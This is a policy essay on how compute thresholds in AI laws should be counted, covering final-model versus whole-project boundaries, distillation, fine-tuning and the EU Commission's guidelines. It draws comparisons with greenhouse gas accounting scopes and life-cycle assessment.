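# Counting Compute for AI Rules: Lessons from Greenhouse Gas Accounting

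## Compute thresholds and the basics of emissions accounting

A compute threshold is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model above which its developer takes on legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication on a computer chip. Compute appeals to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training starts and models trained with more of it have usually been more capable. The best-known threshold, 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros), comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), no model on the market had crossed that threshold at the time. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to do so.

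These laws set a threshold, but they differ, or give little guidance, on what a developer should count toward it. Before a model is finished, its developer also runs experiments, abandons some training runs, and often uses other models to produce training data. Whether any of this belongs in the total depends on the boundary, the line between what a count includes and what it leaves out. Greenhouse gas accounting, which assigns emissions to companies and products, has required such boundaries for more than twenty years, so its rules and disputes are useful evidence of how compute rules might fare.

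### Two figures from late 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish added that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability, that some fell well below the threshold, and that outsiders generally overestimated the compute used. McCandlish also argued that much recent progress has come from better algorithms, so a rule based only on 10^26 FLOP may miss capable models. Anthropic had backed 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

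David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had attacked the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold four days earlier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that it would impose costs on small developers that rich laboratories could absorb far more easily. The article compares the threshold with the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading models, which is a hundred times higher.

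The two figures differ by at least a factor of ten and support opposite policies. If leading models take 10^27 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 extends well beyond them into the ordinary industry. But a threshold of 10^26 misses most of what a leading laboratory sells if the laboratory builds most of its models with less compute than that.

Neither number comes with much explanation of how it was calculated. McCandlish's original post gave an upper limit without saying what it covered. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a short post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish then clarified on X that the figure includes post-training, the work done on a model after its first long training run. Other questions remain, including whether the figure counts failed runs and the compute of any other model that helped.

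The source and scope of Sacks's number are less clear. EconoTimes attributes the 10^27 to Sacks in the line under its headline, but the body of the article gives the figure without attributing it to him, naming a model or citing a source. Sacks had posted on the subject in October, after *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of that post, in which Sacks asks "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" and predicts that the bill will in time cover most of Silicon Valley, but gives no figure for leading models. So the 10^27 is best treated as a rough second-hand estimate, and McCandlish's figure as a first-hand statement with a partly known boundary.

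Both could also be right. McCandlish wrote about "most of the Claude models", so a few others could be much larger. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. A figure for "leading models" may also refer to other companies' models.

Even for a single model, the choice of boundary can determine whether it crosses a threshold. In a hypothetical case, a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the main training run and 2 × 10^25 on post-training. A final-model count, which covers only the compute that shapes the released model, gives 9 × 10^25, just under the California line. The developer also uses 2 × 10^25 on a second model that generated training data, 3 × 10^25 on experiments and 4 × 10^25 on a failed run. A whole-project count, which includes all the compute used in development, gives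 1.8 × 10^26 for the same released model, which puts it over the line.

The operations in a compute count can differ in precision. Chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 16 bits or, more coarsely, in 8 bits. The 8-bit operations are usually about twice as fast, and 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's Rubin chips, by Nesov's figures. The same chips running for the same month can therefore produce a count two to four times higher when a developer trains in 8-bit. Nesov points out that nobody outside Anthropic knows which kind of operation McCandlish was counting.

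### How developers make a model

Developers start with experiments on small models, which let them compare designs with little compute. The next stage is pre-training, the long run that usually gets the most attention in debates about compute. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pre-training, the model goes through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicting each one from those before it, and the training process adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of errors. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pre-training loss, the usual metric for this stage, as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text.

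Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, typically on a much smaller set of chosen examples. The original developer or anyone else with access to the model's parameters can do it. In reinforcement learning the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan explains that Anthropic's models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code, and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Developers group fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together as post-training.

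Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It overlaps with the wider practice of training on synthetic data, which is data that a model generated. In both cases, the model being trained uses the results of another model's computation. After training, the model is deployed for customers to use. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference.

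The stages overlap in practice. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, because the model has to generate each attempt before it can be scored. Pre-training can also continue across releases, and Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic keep pre-training existing models for later releases. If so, someone has to decide whether to count the earlier model's full compute toward the later release or only the compute the developer added.

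For pre-training there is a simple estimate that outsiders and regulators can use:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) uses the standard letters C for compute, N for model size (the number of parameters) and D for dataset size (the number of tokens). The six in C ≈ 6ND is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. To learn from the token, the computer then works backwards through the model to find how each part contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter.

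Meta published the training details of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half of California's.

For closed models, the formula's accuracy depends on guesses about its inputs. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters (the ones used for any given token, since many large models use only a fraction at a time) and were trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After McCandlish's post, Nesov revised the guesses to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, which lowers the result to 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Both sets of guesses looked reasonable to a well-informed outsider, but they put the same models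 on opposite sides of California's threshold.

The formula also covers only one pre-training run, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, any teacher model, and failed runs. A developer who reports 6 × N × D as "training compute" has therefore chosen an accounting boundary, perhaps without noticing.

### The thresholds as they stand

The two oldest thresholds, in the EU and California, differ in how they work as well as in size. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider can ask for release from the extra duties by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California treats every model above 10^26 FLOP as a "frontier model", with no exemption for less capable models, but the strictest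 duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, as the Center for Data Innovation notes.

New York and Illinois have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar measures in Michigan and Massachusetts. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree.

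| Law or proposal | Line (FLOP) | What counts towards it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" | In force |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10^23, indicative | Training compute; the model must also generate language, images or video | Non-binding guidance |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" | In force |
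| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | California's language since the March 2026 amendments | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Matches California | Enacted |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Cumulative compute used in training | In force |
| Great American AI Act (US House) | 10^26 | Matches California | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10^25 | Operations used in training | Circulating in Congress |

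The wording in the third column affects which compute a developer must count. "Cumulative" in the EU text covers more than one run, and a recital to the Act gives "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" as examples. The Commission has since added a longer list of inclusions and exclusions in its guidelines. SB 53 mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. A developer who uses a lot of compute on a teacher model could therefore have a higher count under the EU Act than under SB 53 for the same product.

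The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model and set a floor of $100 million in compute cost. The March 2026 amendments removed both provisions, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The change made the state laws easier to comply with together, but it also removed the only explicit coverage of distilled models in any of the three.

Unlike the other thresholds, the 10^23 figure helps a company work out whether it has a general-purpose model in the first place. The European Commission treats it as a guide, with exceptions in both directions, and describes it as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. By the formula above, that dataset would be about 17 trillion tokens. Under the same guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider in its own right only when its changes take over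 a third as much compute as the original developer spent on training.

The EU does not seem to have changed its main compute threshold, 10^25, in 2026. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires it, and a review was on its priority list for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July, postponed deadlines and banned "nudifier" apps, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the threshold among the package's provisions. The Center for Data Innovation still gave 10^25 as the law at the end of August, and there is no sign of an amendment since.

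Congress is considering several proposals besides the two in the table. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require a licence before release.

SAFE matters most for the question of what to count because it would let a federal standards body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious such input, and "development" covers more than "training". Such a limit would be hard to enforce without counting the compute used across the whole project, regardless of what state laws require.

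### How emissions accounting draws its lines

Greenhouse gas accounting has two main traditions, one for companies and one for products. Compute rules use a few elements of each but don't fully adopt either.

Company emissions accounting is based on the GHG Protocol, a set of standards from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business association. The first edition of its corporate standard appeared in 2001. A company that follows the standard draws up an inventory, a yearly total of its emissions, divided into three scopes. Scope 1 covers the company's direct emissions, such as those from gas burned in a dairy's boilers. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy the company buys, such as those from a power station that burns coal to run the dairy's cold stores. Scope 3 covers all other emissions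 in the value chain, before and after the company's own work, such as methane from cows on the farms that supply the dairy. The corporate standard requires companies to report scopes 1 and 2 but leaves scope 3 optional, although scope 3 is by far the largest for a dairy.

A company has to decide which operations are its own before it can sort emissions into scopes. The GHG Protocol allows more than one method. If the dairy owns 40% of a cheese factory that another firm runs, it counts 40% of the factory's direct emissions under the "equity share" approach and none under "operational control", even though the factory emits the same amount in either case.

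Scope 3 also involves double counting by design, meaning that the same emissions appear in more than one account. A cow's methane is counted in the farmer's scope 1 and again in the dairy's scope 3. The GHG Protocol accepts this because scope 3 is meant to show each company which emissions it might influence. The overlap is a problem only when someone adds the inventories together and treats the sum as a national or industry total. Similarly, if a teacher model's training compute is counted for the teacher and again for every student, the totals may still help to flag each model, but their sum would overstate how much computing took place.

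Life-cycle assessment (LCA) is the accounting tradition for products. It adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. For a carton of milk, that means everything from the fertiliser used to grow the cattle feed to the landfill where the carton ends up. International standards, chiefly ISO 14040 and ISO 14044, set out the procedure.

Most compute thresholds apply to a model, so they look more like a product assessment than a company inventory. An inventory of everything a developer's chips did in a year automatically includes failed runs, but when counting compute for one model, someone has to decide which model, if any, each failed run belongs to.

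An LCA result always refers to a functional unit, the amount of service the product delivers. For milk packaging, the unit might be one litre delivered to a customer. Comparisons without a functional unit can be misleading. Suppose making a one-litre glass bottle causes 400 grams of emissions and making a one-litre carton causes 40. The carton has lower emissions per container, but if the dairy fills each bottle twenty times, making the glass causes only 20 grams per litre delivered. The comparison then depends on emissions from washing and transport. Compute thresholds have no functional unit. They apply to total compute, regardless of how many people the model serves or what it can do for them.

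Allocation means dividing the emissions from a shared process among its products. A dairy farm, for example, sells milk and meat from the same methane-emitting cows. Suppose the farm emits 1,000 tonnes a year and earns 90% of its income from milk. Allocation by price assigns 900 tonnes to milk. If milk supplies 80% of the protein the farm sells, allocation by protein assigns it 800 tonnes. Under ISO 14044, practitioners should avoid allocation where they can, for instance by studying each process separately. Otherwise, they should look for a physical basis for the division, and use price only if they can't find one. A teacher model with five student models presents the same problem. Each student could be assigned all of the teacher's compute, a fifth of it, a share based on how much text it received, or none.

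A cut-off rule lets the accountant leave out inputs too small to matter. A life-cycle assessment of a carton of milk might omit the fluid used to clean the pipes because it makes up less than 1% of the materials by mass. The rule saves a lot of work, but it has two well-known weaknesses: small omissions can add up to a large one, and the accountant needs at least a rough figure for an item to know that it is small. A developer who ran several hundred minor experiments to develop a model would face both problems when counting its compute.

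## The case for counting only compute that shapes the final model

Suppose two developers release identical models, each trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but one developer first lost a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP to corrupted data. A final-model count gives both models the same figure. A whole-project count gives 9 × 10^25 for one and 1.3 × 10^26 for the other, so only the second would exceed California's threshold. If the purpose of counting compute is to indicate what a model can do, identical models should get the same count.

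The evidence linking compute to capability also comes mainly from training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a comparison of 231 language models in which models from larger training runs predicted text better. The comparison gives no evidence that a developer's total research spending would predict capability equally well.

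A second advantage is that developers can forecast the compute for a large run, because they have to plan it and reserve the chips. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer usually knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run whether the model will cross a threshold. Failures can't be planned, so a count that includes failed runs could push a model over the threshold without warning. This argument is weaker for compute used in earlier experiments, because the developer can know that total by the time the final run begins.

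A final-model count is also easier to tie to one model. A training run has a start date, a set of chips and a known design, so any two firms can total its compute in the same way. Research compute is harder to assign because an experiment on filtering web pages, for example, might contribute to three later models and a published paper, and someone would have to decide how much of its compute to count toward each model. Under ISO 14044, practitioners should avoid this kind of allocation where they can, and a final-model count mostly avoids it.

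Finally, Erben and colleagues warn that any compute threshold gives developers an incentive to use methods that need little compute, and may discourage research that needs a lot of compute now but would be valuable later. Counting every experiment would extend that pressure to all of a laboratory's work, including its safety tests.

### Counting a single run

Supporters of this view disagree about how much work counts as shaping a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, gives the narrowest of three main versions in its 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The Forum would prefer thresholds based directly on capabilities but accepts compute as a stand-in until those are ready.

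The Forum counts all numerical operations equally, whatever their precision, including faster 8-bit operations, because it considers the number of operations the main driver of capability. Erben and colleagues agree for ordinary number formats, because a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit with the same number of operations.

They are less consistent about BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler binary operations. They suggest that the six in the 6ND formula could fall as low as 0.16 for such models. But they derive that figure from the energy each operation uses, so a developer who applied it would be counting energy rather than arithmetic.

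The Forum's version has two especially important exclusions. The first is discarded branches, which are versions of a model that the developer tried and abandoned. The Forum leaves them out because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. That is true of the model's parameters but less obviously true of its design, since developers often choose a design after seeing others fail.

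The other exclusion is recomputed activations. Training on a token requires the intermediate results (activations) from its first pass through the model. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and calculate them again when needed. Recomputing all of them repeats the first pass, which adds two operations per parameter for each token to the usual six. The Forum excludes this extra work because it increases the arithmetic by a third without improving the model.

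The Forum also defines what counts as one model. If a developer joins several separately trained models and then trains the result further, the Forum treats it as a single model and counts all the compute. A chat model and a separate safety filter that work together count as two models, each with its own compute total, because they were not trained together.

The remaining rules reduce paperwork. Developers may use approximations that change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring minor parts of the network. If several variants of one base model cross a threshold, the developer reports only the best one in each period, for example every six months. The developer may choose how to measure "best", so a variant with mediocre overall scores and one dangerous skill could go unreported.

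The brief does not mention synthetic data or distillation, so even a firm that followed it closely would not know whether to count the compute used by a second model that generated its training data.

### A test for borderline computation

Erben and colleagues try to settle such cases with a general test. They ask two questions about any piece of computation:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
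2. Does it create inputs that depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes, and is excluded otherwise. The second question separates work that only this model could use from work that another developer could reuse, such as building a standard dataset.

The answer to that second question can change the count greatly, as with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move in its practice games, the program searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training the network on the resulting move took about 10^11 FLOP, more than 500 times less. Counting only the parameter updates would therefore miss nearly all the compute. Erben and colleagues include the search because the practice positions were useful to the network as it was at that moment and would be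 much less useful to a different model. The same reasoning should apply to the attempts that a language model generates during reinforcement learning.

The test gives a very different result for Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. AllenAI gave it a round of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The institute made these pairs by collecting answers from several models and having another model grade them. Other developers could reuse this data, so Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to produce it.

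They do count the preference training and the step that calculates how likely an earlier version of Tülu was to give each answer. Together these come to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for training the original model. This round of training raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

Reusability is an odd basis for measuring capability, because a dataset improves a model by the same amount whether or not a competitor could also use it. Erben and colleagues' better argument is the practical one that nobody can reliably work out how much of a helper model's compute ends up as capability in another model, and that an inspector may not be able to tell which parts of a dataset a machine wrote. They also concede that the AI Act suggests otherwise, since its recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts.

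They agree with the Forum about discarded branches, but for a different reason. They regard experiments as contributions to the field's general progress, like earlier published work that every developer builds on. This reasoning fits published experiments better than those whose results a company keeps to itself.

Model merging produces a new set of parameters from several existing ones, so it passes the test. Erben and colleagues count any shared base once and add the compute specific to each version. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a base model, uses another 10^25 on each of three specialised versions, and merges them. The merged model's count is 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding up each version's total compute would count the base three times and give 1.8 × 10^26.

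Their rule is much more lenient for mixture-of-experts models, which contain several sub-networks and use only some of them for any given token. When a developer builds one out of existing models, only the largest component counts, so ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25, not 10^26. Erben and colleagues argue that such a mixture draws on existing capabilities and does not necessarily create new ones. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and suggest that regulators switch to adding up the compute of all the components if that starts to happen.

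This seems inconsistent with their own test, because the parameters of all ten models go into the product. The Forum would count all ten if the developer then trained them together, so the industry's version is stricter on this point.

Compute used for safety training is not exempt. Erben and colleagues point out that techniques that make a model safer are often hard to distinguish from those that make it more capable, and that many do both.

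They then add a cut-off rule that lets a developer leave out minor operations that together make up less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. The limit applies to the sum of the omitted items, so small omissions can't add up to a large one, as they can in life-cycle assessment. But the developer still needs a rough figure for each item.

The rule can determine whether a count near a threshold exceeds it. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on major items and 1.6 × 10^25 on minor ones, the minor items are 15% of the total. Leaving them out reduces the count from 1.06 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25.

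Erben and colleagues arrived at 20% by rounding up the amount by which two ways of estimating the same run tend to disagree. The figure therefore reflects measurement error rather than evidence that smaller items are harmless, and some of their own examples suggest otherwise. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the post-training that improved its reasoning. A 1.3-billion-parameter model went from 45% to 68% on a school mathematics test after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. The regulator can ask for details of such items, but it would first have to suspect that they mattered.

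### Counting everything that contributed to capabilities

Only the broadest of the three versions matters in law. It appears in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act.

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For ordinary general-purpose models, including when it applies its 10^23 FLOP guide, it counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, it uses "cumulative" compute, which as a general rule means all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. A developer who trains a small model on a lot of private synthetic data could therefore have a higher compute figure for the 10^25 FLOP systemic-risk threshold than for the 10^23 guide.

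The Commission gives the examples below rather than a complete list of what counts toward cumulative compute, because methods change too quickly. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Reward models and value functions are helper models for reinforcement learning. A reward model scores an attempt, and a value function predicts how well an attempt will turn out.

| Compute | Counts towards 10^25? | The Commission's reason |
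|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes | It contributes directly to the model |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including rejected samples | Yes | The developer needed the whole batch to find the samples it kept |
| Training existing models whose parameters the developer merges, averages or builds on | Yes | None beyond the general rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may look the same as other public data |
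| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research, and synthetic data experiments that fail | No | They help only through lessons learnt by humans |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | None given |
| Training reward models and value functions | No | None given |
| Recomputing activations | No | It only saves memory |

The Commission's treatment of rejected samples goes well beyond the Joint Research Centre study. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. All 100 count, because the developer could not have picked the ten without making the rest. But if the developer discards the whole batch as a failed experiment, none of it counts, even though the chips did the same work. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to count what went into the model. It also means a developer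 needs to record what happened to each batch as well as how much compute it took.

The exclusion for public data might inadvertently let a developer remove a large item from its compute count by publishing the dataset, although this would also give the data to its competitors.

The most disputed exclusion is the compute used to train the teacher model. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private data with the teacher, but it leaves out the teacher's training, which usually takes much more compute, even when the teacher belongs to the same developer.

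But the Commission is stricter than Erben and colleagues about combined models. The ten-part mixture they would count as 10^25 FLOP comes to 10^26 FLOP under the guidelines, which include the compute used to train all the combined parameters.

The Commission also defines a single model broadly. It treats everything a developer does after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's life, both before and after release. So if a laboratory keeps pre-training an old model for later releases, the earlier compute still counts. The developer has to estimate the total compute before the large run begins and, if that estimate is below the threshold, keep monitoring the total.

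These differences can change how a model is classified. The hypothetical developer in the previous section used 9 × 10^25 FLOP on training and post-training and 2 × 10^25 on a second model that generated data. Suppose 1.5 × 10^25 of the FLOP used on the second model went to generating private data and the rest to training it. Erben and colleagues' test gives 9 × 10^25, because other developers could reuse the data. The Commission's method includes the data generation and gives 1.05 × 10^26. Both are final-model counts, but only the Commission's exceeds a threshold of 10^26.

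The guidelines do not appear to have changed since July 2025. Mayer Brown dates them to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but the content it describes matches the 2025 text, so those dates are probably mistakes. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or new technology makes it necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission still had not agreed to update the related 10^25 threshold, despite requests from experts and EU governments.

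The list of exclusions matters more in practice now that the Commission can fine developers. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### How far the comparison with Scope 1 holds

A final-model count resembles Scope 1 reporting in that a firm reports what it controls and can measure, and different firms can use the same method. A dairy controls its own boilers and can calculate their emissions from its gas bills without asking its farmers for data. Similarly, a developer has the records of its own training run and doesn't need figures from the makers of other models that contributed to it.

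A figure that is easy for the firm to measure may still be hard for others to check. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute.

The comparison fails for waste, which Scope 1 includes. If a dairy leaves a boiler running all night by mistake, the emissions still count. A developer's failed runs and experiments also happen on chips it controls and can monitor, so a strict equivalent of Scope 1 would include them, along with any teacher model the developer trained itself. Control and ease of measurement can justify leaving out another company's teacher model, but not a developer's own failures. To exclude those, supporters of a final-model count have to argue that identical models should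 get identical figures, or that research is hard to assign to one model.

This approach can miss most of the compute that made a model possible. Similarly, a dairy's Scope 1 figure omits the methane from its suppliers' cows, which far exceeds its boilers' emissions. A developer could use 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher model and 2 × 10^25 to train a student that learns from it. If the developer released only the student, the Commission's method would count the 2 × 10^25 and the compute used to generate the training data, but none of the 3 × 10^26.

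A narrow boundary also lets a firm lower its count by moving work outside it. A dairy that sells its lorries and hires a haulier reports lower Scope 1 emissions for the same deliveries. Similarly, a developer can shorten the final run and put more work into a teacher model or a public dataset, which may lower its count without making the model less capable. Erben and colleagues expect some of this under any definition, and warn that each will encourage designs that comply on paper but defeat the purpose of the count.

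## The case for counting the whole development project

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for a wider boundary because a narrow one gives developers an incentive to move work outside it. When the count covers the whole development project, moving an operation from one stage to another does not change the total. When they wrote, the only openly available guidance they knew of was the Frontier Model Forum's brief, and they noted that the Forum represents industry interests.

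Developers now do more work outside the main training run than they did when lawmakers chose the first thresholds. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pre-training made up 90–99% of total training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so counting only that stage would have missed little. Developers have since begun to rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training for reasoning. According to Epoch AI, these methods can use a lot of compute, and current rules often don't account for it.

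A developer's compute count can fall even if the developer is not trying to avoid regulation. Small models are cheaper to run, so a developer may have good commercial reasons to use a lot of compute on a teacher model and release only the smaller student.

### What a whole-project count can leave out

Casper and colleagues set out seven principles, which combine a broad boundary with exemptions for openly available resources and for work done only to reduce risk.

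Under the first exemption, a developer who trains on a public dataset doesn't have to add the compute that someone else used to produce it. This is practical, since the developer may have no way to find out that figure. The exemption covers only open resources, which means data that other developers can get. Erben and colleagues propose a broader exclusion for reusable data, which covers private data too.

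On its own, this exemption would let a laboratory publish a dataset or a teacher model and train its product with it the next day. Casper and colleagues therefore add a six-month exception, which stops a developer from exempting its own partial releases. The exclusion for public data in the European Commission's guidelines (2025) has the same weakness and no such delay. A developer that can wait longer than six months could presumably still claim the exemption, but waiting is a serious drawback for a laboratory that releases several models a year.

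The exemption for open resources can also make a whole-project count lower than a final-model count. Llama 3.1 405B, whose parameters anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If another company trained it further with 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, California's wording would include the original run, for a total of 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP. A literal reading of the exemption would count only the company's own 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a reasonable measure of the compute the company used, but a weaker indicator of what the model can do.

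The exemption for risk reduction is meant to avoid penalising safety work. A developer that has used 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP might want to use another 2 × 10^24 to train its model to refuse dangerous requests. If that compute counts, the model crosses California's threshold, so the developer could avoid the law's duties by skipping the training.

Erben and colleagues oppose any exemption based on a technique's intended purpose. Safety training often adds capability too, as AllenAI's preference training did for Tülu 405B, so they argue that such exemptions make the definition of cumulative compute less coherent and less useful.

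Limiting the exemption to work done *only* to reduce risk answers part of this objection. Preference training would not qualify, because it also makes a model more useful, but much other safety training would fail to qualify for the same reason. The clearest cases left would be evaluations and red-teaming, which the European Commission already excludes. A looser reading would cover more safety work, but it would also let developers describe ordinary training as safety training, and an inspector can check what a training run did much more easily than why the developer ran it.

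### Adjusting thresholds for saved compute

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, start instead from the problem that some techniques reach a given capability with less training compute, so a model can stay below a threshold that an equally capable model would cross. They propose a separate adjustment for each technique. Their US figures use the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force, but the same arithmetic applies to the state laws.

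Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning compute only when it exceeds 15% of the compute used for the original training. They want to separate ordinary customisation from what they call "disguised model retraining". Fine-tuning is very common and typically uses less than 1% of the pre-training compute. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone. Pistillo and Villalobos also think it undesirable to count all the fine-tuning that brings a model into line with human preferences. Their rule would usually exempt this work because it uses little compute, so nobody would have to judge its purpose.

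The 15% comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's compute to its performance. In the law they take from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 *Chinchilla* paper, a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The error varies by about 1% through chance, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for a fall of 2%, which they can be 95% confident is real. The compute needed for that improvement is:

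0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer would therefore need 14.4% more compute, rounded up to 15%. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned it with 1.2 × 10^25, or 13%, the count would stay at 9 × 10^25. Fine-tuning with 1.4 × 10^25, or nearly 16%, would raise it to 1.04 × 10^26. Splitting the fine-tuning into smaller rounds would not keep it out of the count, because the 15% threshold applies to their total.

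This calculation measures general improvement in predicting text, which is a poor guide to specific skills. Pistillo and Villalobos show test scores for three families of models whose fine-tuning used less than 10% of their training compute, and acknowledge that such training can have a large effect on narrow tasks. They also cite a method that greatly improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The 15% rule would therefore cover large-scale retraining but could miss a small amount of training in one dangerous skill. It would also weaken California's current law, which has no minimum for fine-tuning.

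Their second adjustment is for model reuse, which means building a new model with the help of an existing one. This includes distillation and two related methods, kickstarting and reincarnation. In kickstarting, a trained model guides a student that may eventually outperform it. In one experiment, a kickstarted model needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match a model trained from scratch. Reincarnation uses previously trained models to speed up reinforcement learning. The estimated saving is 10 to 15 times if the new model only has to match the old one, and 2 to 5 times if it has to surpass it.

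Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a compute saving of up to ten times for all three methods. The evidence for distillation is mixed. Some of their examples compare the sizes of the teacher and student models rather than their training compute. In the one comparison they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a saving of only 2.5 times. They acknowledge that their estimates rely on experiments designed for other purposes and that better measurements are needed.

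One proposal includes two possible rules for reused models. Under the first, if a teacher model exceeded the compute threshold, its student would face the same duties as a model above the threshold. This would cover an "incognito" teacher, which a developer trains above the threshold but never releases, as long as regulators check for unreleased models. The second rule would lower the threshold for reused models tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Nobody would need to know the teacher's compute, which is useful when the teacher belongs to another company. But if most developers use distillation, this rule would lower the threshold tenfold for most of the industry.

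Pistillo and Villalobos thought regulators could manage the additional work. At the end of 2024, they counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 with models above 10^24. They also warned that the number could grow quickly because distillation is cheap. For example, a team of six developed Orca, which learned from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

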